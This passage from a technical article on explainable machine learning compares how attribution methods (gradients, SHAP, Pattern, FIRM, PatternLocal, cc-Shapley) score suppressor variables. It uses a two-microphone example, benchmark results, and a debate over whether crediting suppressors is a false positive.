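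| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, drawing missing features independently | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley values, drawing missing features realistically | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 4 | 2 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM | 0.71 | 0 |

LIME behaves like the gradient because, when its samples are normally distributed, its coefficients on a linear model are roughly proportional to the model's weights. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that reverses a decision, also change x₂.

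Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. The output here is the voice, which doesn't covary with the traffic, so x₂ scores zero. FIRM measures how much the average output varies with the feature's value. The average output is the same at every traffic level, so x₂ again scores zero.

The Shapley value of x₂ depends on the quantity divided among the features. If that quantity is the share of variance explained, x₂ scores zero when the calculation uses the full model's weights throughout, but gets a non-zero score when it trains a new model for each set of features.

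Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of methods such as Pattern to their use of the correlations in the training data. This can't be the whole reason, because Shapley values that draw missing features realistically use the same correlations and still credit x₂. Pattern and FIRM also measure each feature's association with the output separately, without holding the other features fixed.

The 2021 benchmark by Wilming and colleagues tested attribution methods on images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal appeared only on the left, and a distracting pattern overlapped part of it and extended to the right. The researchers trained logistic regressions on 100 such datasets and measured the probability that each method scored an informative pixel above an uninformative one, where 0.5 is chance. LIME and permutation importance levelled off near 0.6 even when the classifier was almost perfect, while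 Pattern and FIRM approached 1 and SHAP fell in between.

These results concern linear models and suppressors that have no relation to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the outcome, and they acknowledge that the correct score is unclear when there is some correlation.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend Pattern to individual predictions of non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, works in four steps:

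1. Fit a linear surrogate around the input with LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient-based explainer. Call its weights w.
2. Take real training examples and weight them by their closeness to the input.
3. Compute the surrogate's output for each example, ỹ = w·x.
4. Predict each feature from ỹ by regression. The slope is the feature's score.

With a penalty λ on squared slopes, the score of feature j is

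aⱼ = cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (var(ỹ) + λ)

where the covariance and variance use the weights from step 2. The method uses the surrogate's output instead of the true outcome because it is meant to explain the model rather than the task. For the microphones, w is (1, −1) and ỹ is the voice. If all examples have equal weight and λ is zero, the scores are (1, 0).

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the non-linear case with two signals that share a noise source. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the outcome is the sign of s₁s₂. A perfect classifier computes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial scores on a smooth version of this classifier, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

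They also offer a proof that x₃ scores exactly zero for any kernel that depends only on distance. But the proof uses the features' covariances over all the data, and a narrow kernel changes those covariances. The scores below show the effect in the microphone example, using a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation h and no penalty.

| Kernel width h | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1 | 0 |
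| 3 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.44 |

As the kernel narrows, the scores become proportional to the surrogate's weights again, and the suppressor again receives a nonzero score. Within a small neighbourhood, the two recordings vary together too little for the regression to detect their shared noise. PatternLocal can therefore remove suppressors only by being somewhat less local.

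The main benchmark, *XAI-TRIS* (2023), hides Tetris-like shapes in noise. In some versions the noise is correlated across pixels, so background pixels act as suppressors, just as the background of a photograph can help a model correct for lighting. Gjølbye and colleagues used 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels and networks with at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal did better than the other explainers when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and correlated noise, two edge-detection filters that don't use the model did at least as well as PatternLocal.

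PatternLocal also did well with uncorrelated noise, where there are no suppressors to remove, so part of its advantage must have another source. Perhaps averaging over training examples makes the maps less noisy. Another experiment provides better evidence about suppressors, because LIME's results worsened as the share of correlated noise rose, while PatternLocal's remained stable.

The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are mixed. The table shows two errors (lower is better). "Distance" is how far the scores would have to move to match the lesions, and "outside" is the share of the score that falls outside them. Gjølbye and colleagues computed both for complete attributions and for only the parts scoring above 0.9 out of 1.

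| Explainer | Distance, all | Outside, all | Distance, top | Outside, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

When complete attributions were compared, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than the gradient-based explainers. When only the top scores were compared, it had the smallest distance, and it selected an average of 2.5 superpixels per scan, compared with LIME's 4.5. But 83% of its top scores still fell outside the lesions. Much more of Integrated Gradients' top scores fell inside the lesions, although its results varied greatly between scans.

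The tuning also makes these results hard to reproduce in practice. Gjølbye and colleagues chose each explainer's settings by comparing its attributions with the correct answers on separate images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, while the plain gradient had none. A hospital with real scans wouldn't have the correct answers, so it would have to choose the kernel width some other way.

Gjølbye and colleagues argue that PatternLocal stays faithful to the model because it starts from a faithful surrogate, but they report no test of this. The microphones are a counterexample, because a score of zero for x₂ implies that changing x₂ has no effect, but raising it by one unit lowers the output by one.

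PatternLocal can also credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a third microphone records the voice plus independent hiss. The model gives it a weight of zero, because x₁ − x₂ already recovers the voice exactly. But the third recording has the same covariance with the output as x₁, so with a very wide kernel both features score 1.

### False positive or misreading?

Haufe and colleagues regard a non-zero score for a suppressor as a false positive. They argue that people use attributions to check models against expert knowledge, discover new associations and find out what to change, and that all of these uses depend on a link between the named features and the outcome. They therefore require that a feature get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and they call this the statistical association property. Faithfulness tests can't enforce this requirement,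 because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse and explainers therefore score better on these tests when they name it.

The opposing view is that the attribution correctly describes what the model does, and that the mistake is to read it as a description of the world. The microphone example gives a practical argument for this view. If the traffic microphone fails and records silence, the model no longer removes any noise, and the share of variance explained falls from 100% to zero. An engineer who had seen a score of zero for the traffic microphone (x₂) would have had no reason to protect it.

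Chen and colleagues defend attributions that are "true to the model" for most uses, but not all. In their test on loan data, they changed hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when features were ranked by SHAP scores that treat them as independent than when they were ranked by Shapley values that follow correlations. This result is almost guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's score under independence equals how much the prediction falls when that feature is set to its average. The test also measured only the prediction, and Haufe and colleagues point out that changing a suppressor can change a model's output without changing the actual outcome.

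For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer attributions that are "true to the data". They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a lasso model to predict it. Shapley values that account for correlations between features identified more of the 40 genes, because they also credited genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. Crediting features that the model doesn't use can also look like an error, as when these values gave body mass index a score in a mortality model trained without it. They also don't satisfy Haufe and colleagues' requirement, since they give the traffic microphone a score of −0.25.

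Strictly requiring features to be associated with the outcome produces false negatives. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) gives the example of two independent coin flips and an outcome that is 1 if they differ. Neither coin alone carries any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. The statistical association property would require an explainer to give both coins a score of zero, which would leave the prediction unexplained.

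Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough and propose using causal knowledge. In their example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes after the patient has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose, so for a given reading, having eaten more carbohydrates makes diabetes less likely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative association with diabetes, as if eating them protected against it.

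Their method calculates how informative each feature is about the outcome when someone sets the other features by intervention instead of observing them. If someone sets the glucose level directly, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast carries no information about diabetes and scores zero. The two coins keep their scores if they cause the outcome, because setting one coin leaves the other informative.

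For the microphones, this method gives (1.25, 0). These scores no longer add up to the output of 1, so the attribution doesn't divide the prediction among the features. The method also needs a causal diagram, which data alone generally can't provide.

Neither position is enough by itself when the feature is a protected attribute. Suppose a hiring test underrates women and a model adds points to their scores to correct for this. An attribution that includes gender describes the formula correctly, but a compliance officer can't tell from it whether the model discriminates or removes a bias. An attribution that omits gender hides the adjustment. The officer needs to know both the model's weight on gender and how gender relates to the test and to job performance.

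A highlighted background in an image may not be evidence of suppression. *Feature salience* (2026) tests explainers on watermarked images and concludes that visual prominence, rather than information about the task, drives the explanations.

### Precision and short lists

The two positions imply different gold sets. For the three microphones, the features the model uses are {x₁, x₂}, and the features related to the outcome are {x₁, x₃}. The table shows how the same answers score against each set.

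| Features named | Precision, model | Recall, model | Precision, outcome | Recall, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ (plain gradient) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁, x₃ (Pattern) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The plain gradient scores perfectly when tested against a linear model's coefficients, but here half of the features it selects count as false positives if the gold set contains only features that carry information about the outcome. Wilming and colleagues define both kinds of gold set in their 2021 paper but score explainers only against the one based on the outcome. Their scoring does not penalise an explainer for selecting x₃, although the model does not use it.

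Some benchmarks avoid the conflict by assuming that an accurate model relies less on features unrelated to the label. Zhou and colleagues make this assumption when they add features such as a white border on randomly chosen images. It is reasonable for a border that is unrelated to everything else in the image, but it would be wrong for the traffic microphone, which the model needs in order to be accurate.

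A limit on the number of features makes the choice of gold set more important, because suppressors can take up places on the list. In one case from the 2023 analysis, with c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the formula gives weights of about 0.44 for the informative feature and 0.90 for the suppressor. A list of one feature ranked by weight would contain only the suppressor. The difference in weights is partly due to units, since x₂ varies less than x₁, but ranking by contribution doesn't solve the problem. With the original two microphones, the suppressor has the larger contribution for 35% of inputs.

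With more features, the suppressors can crowd out informative ones. Suppose a blood marker x₁ reflects a disease but also depends on diet and the time of day, which x₂ and x₃ measure. A separate symptom, x₄, carries further information about the disease. If the model is

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 0.5x₄

then the three largest weights belong to x₁, x₂ and x₃. The list has a precision of 1 for the model but only 1/3 for the outcome, and it omits the symptom that a doctor could have checked.

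Removing the suppressors from the list makes it less faithful. At the microphone input (3, 2), setting the suppressor x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 3. Haufe and colleagues note that a sparse model may still need suppressors to predict well, so training one doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) suggests a way to present both kinds of relevance. It argues that a single score mixes what a feature contributes alone with what it contributes in cooperation with others, and separates the two for measures of a whole model's predictive power. For the original two microphones, x₁ alone explains 50% of the variance, x₂ alone explains 0%, and their cooperation explains the other 50%. Reporting these figures separately would show that x₂ is useful only together with x₁, but would make the explanation longer.
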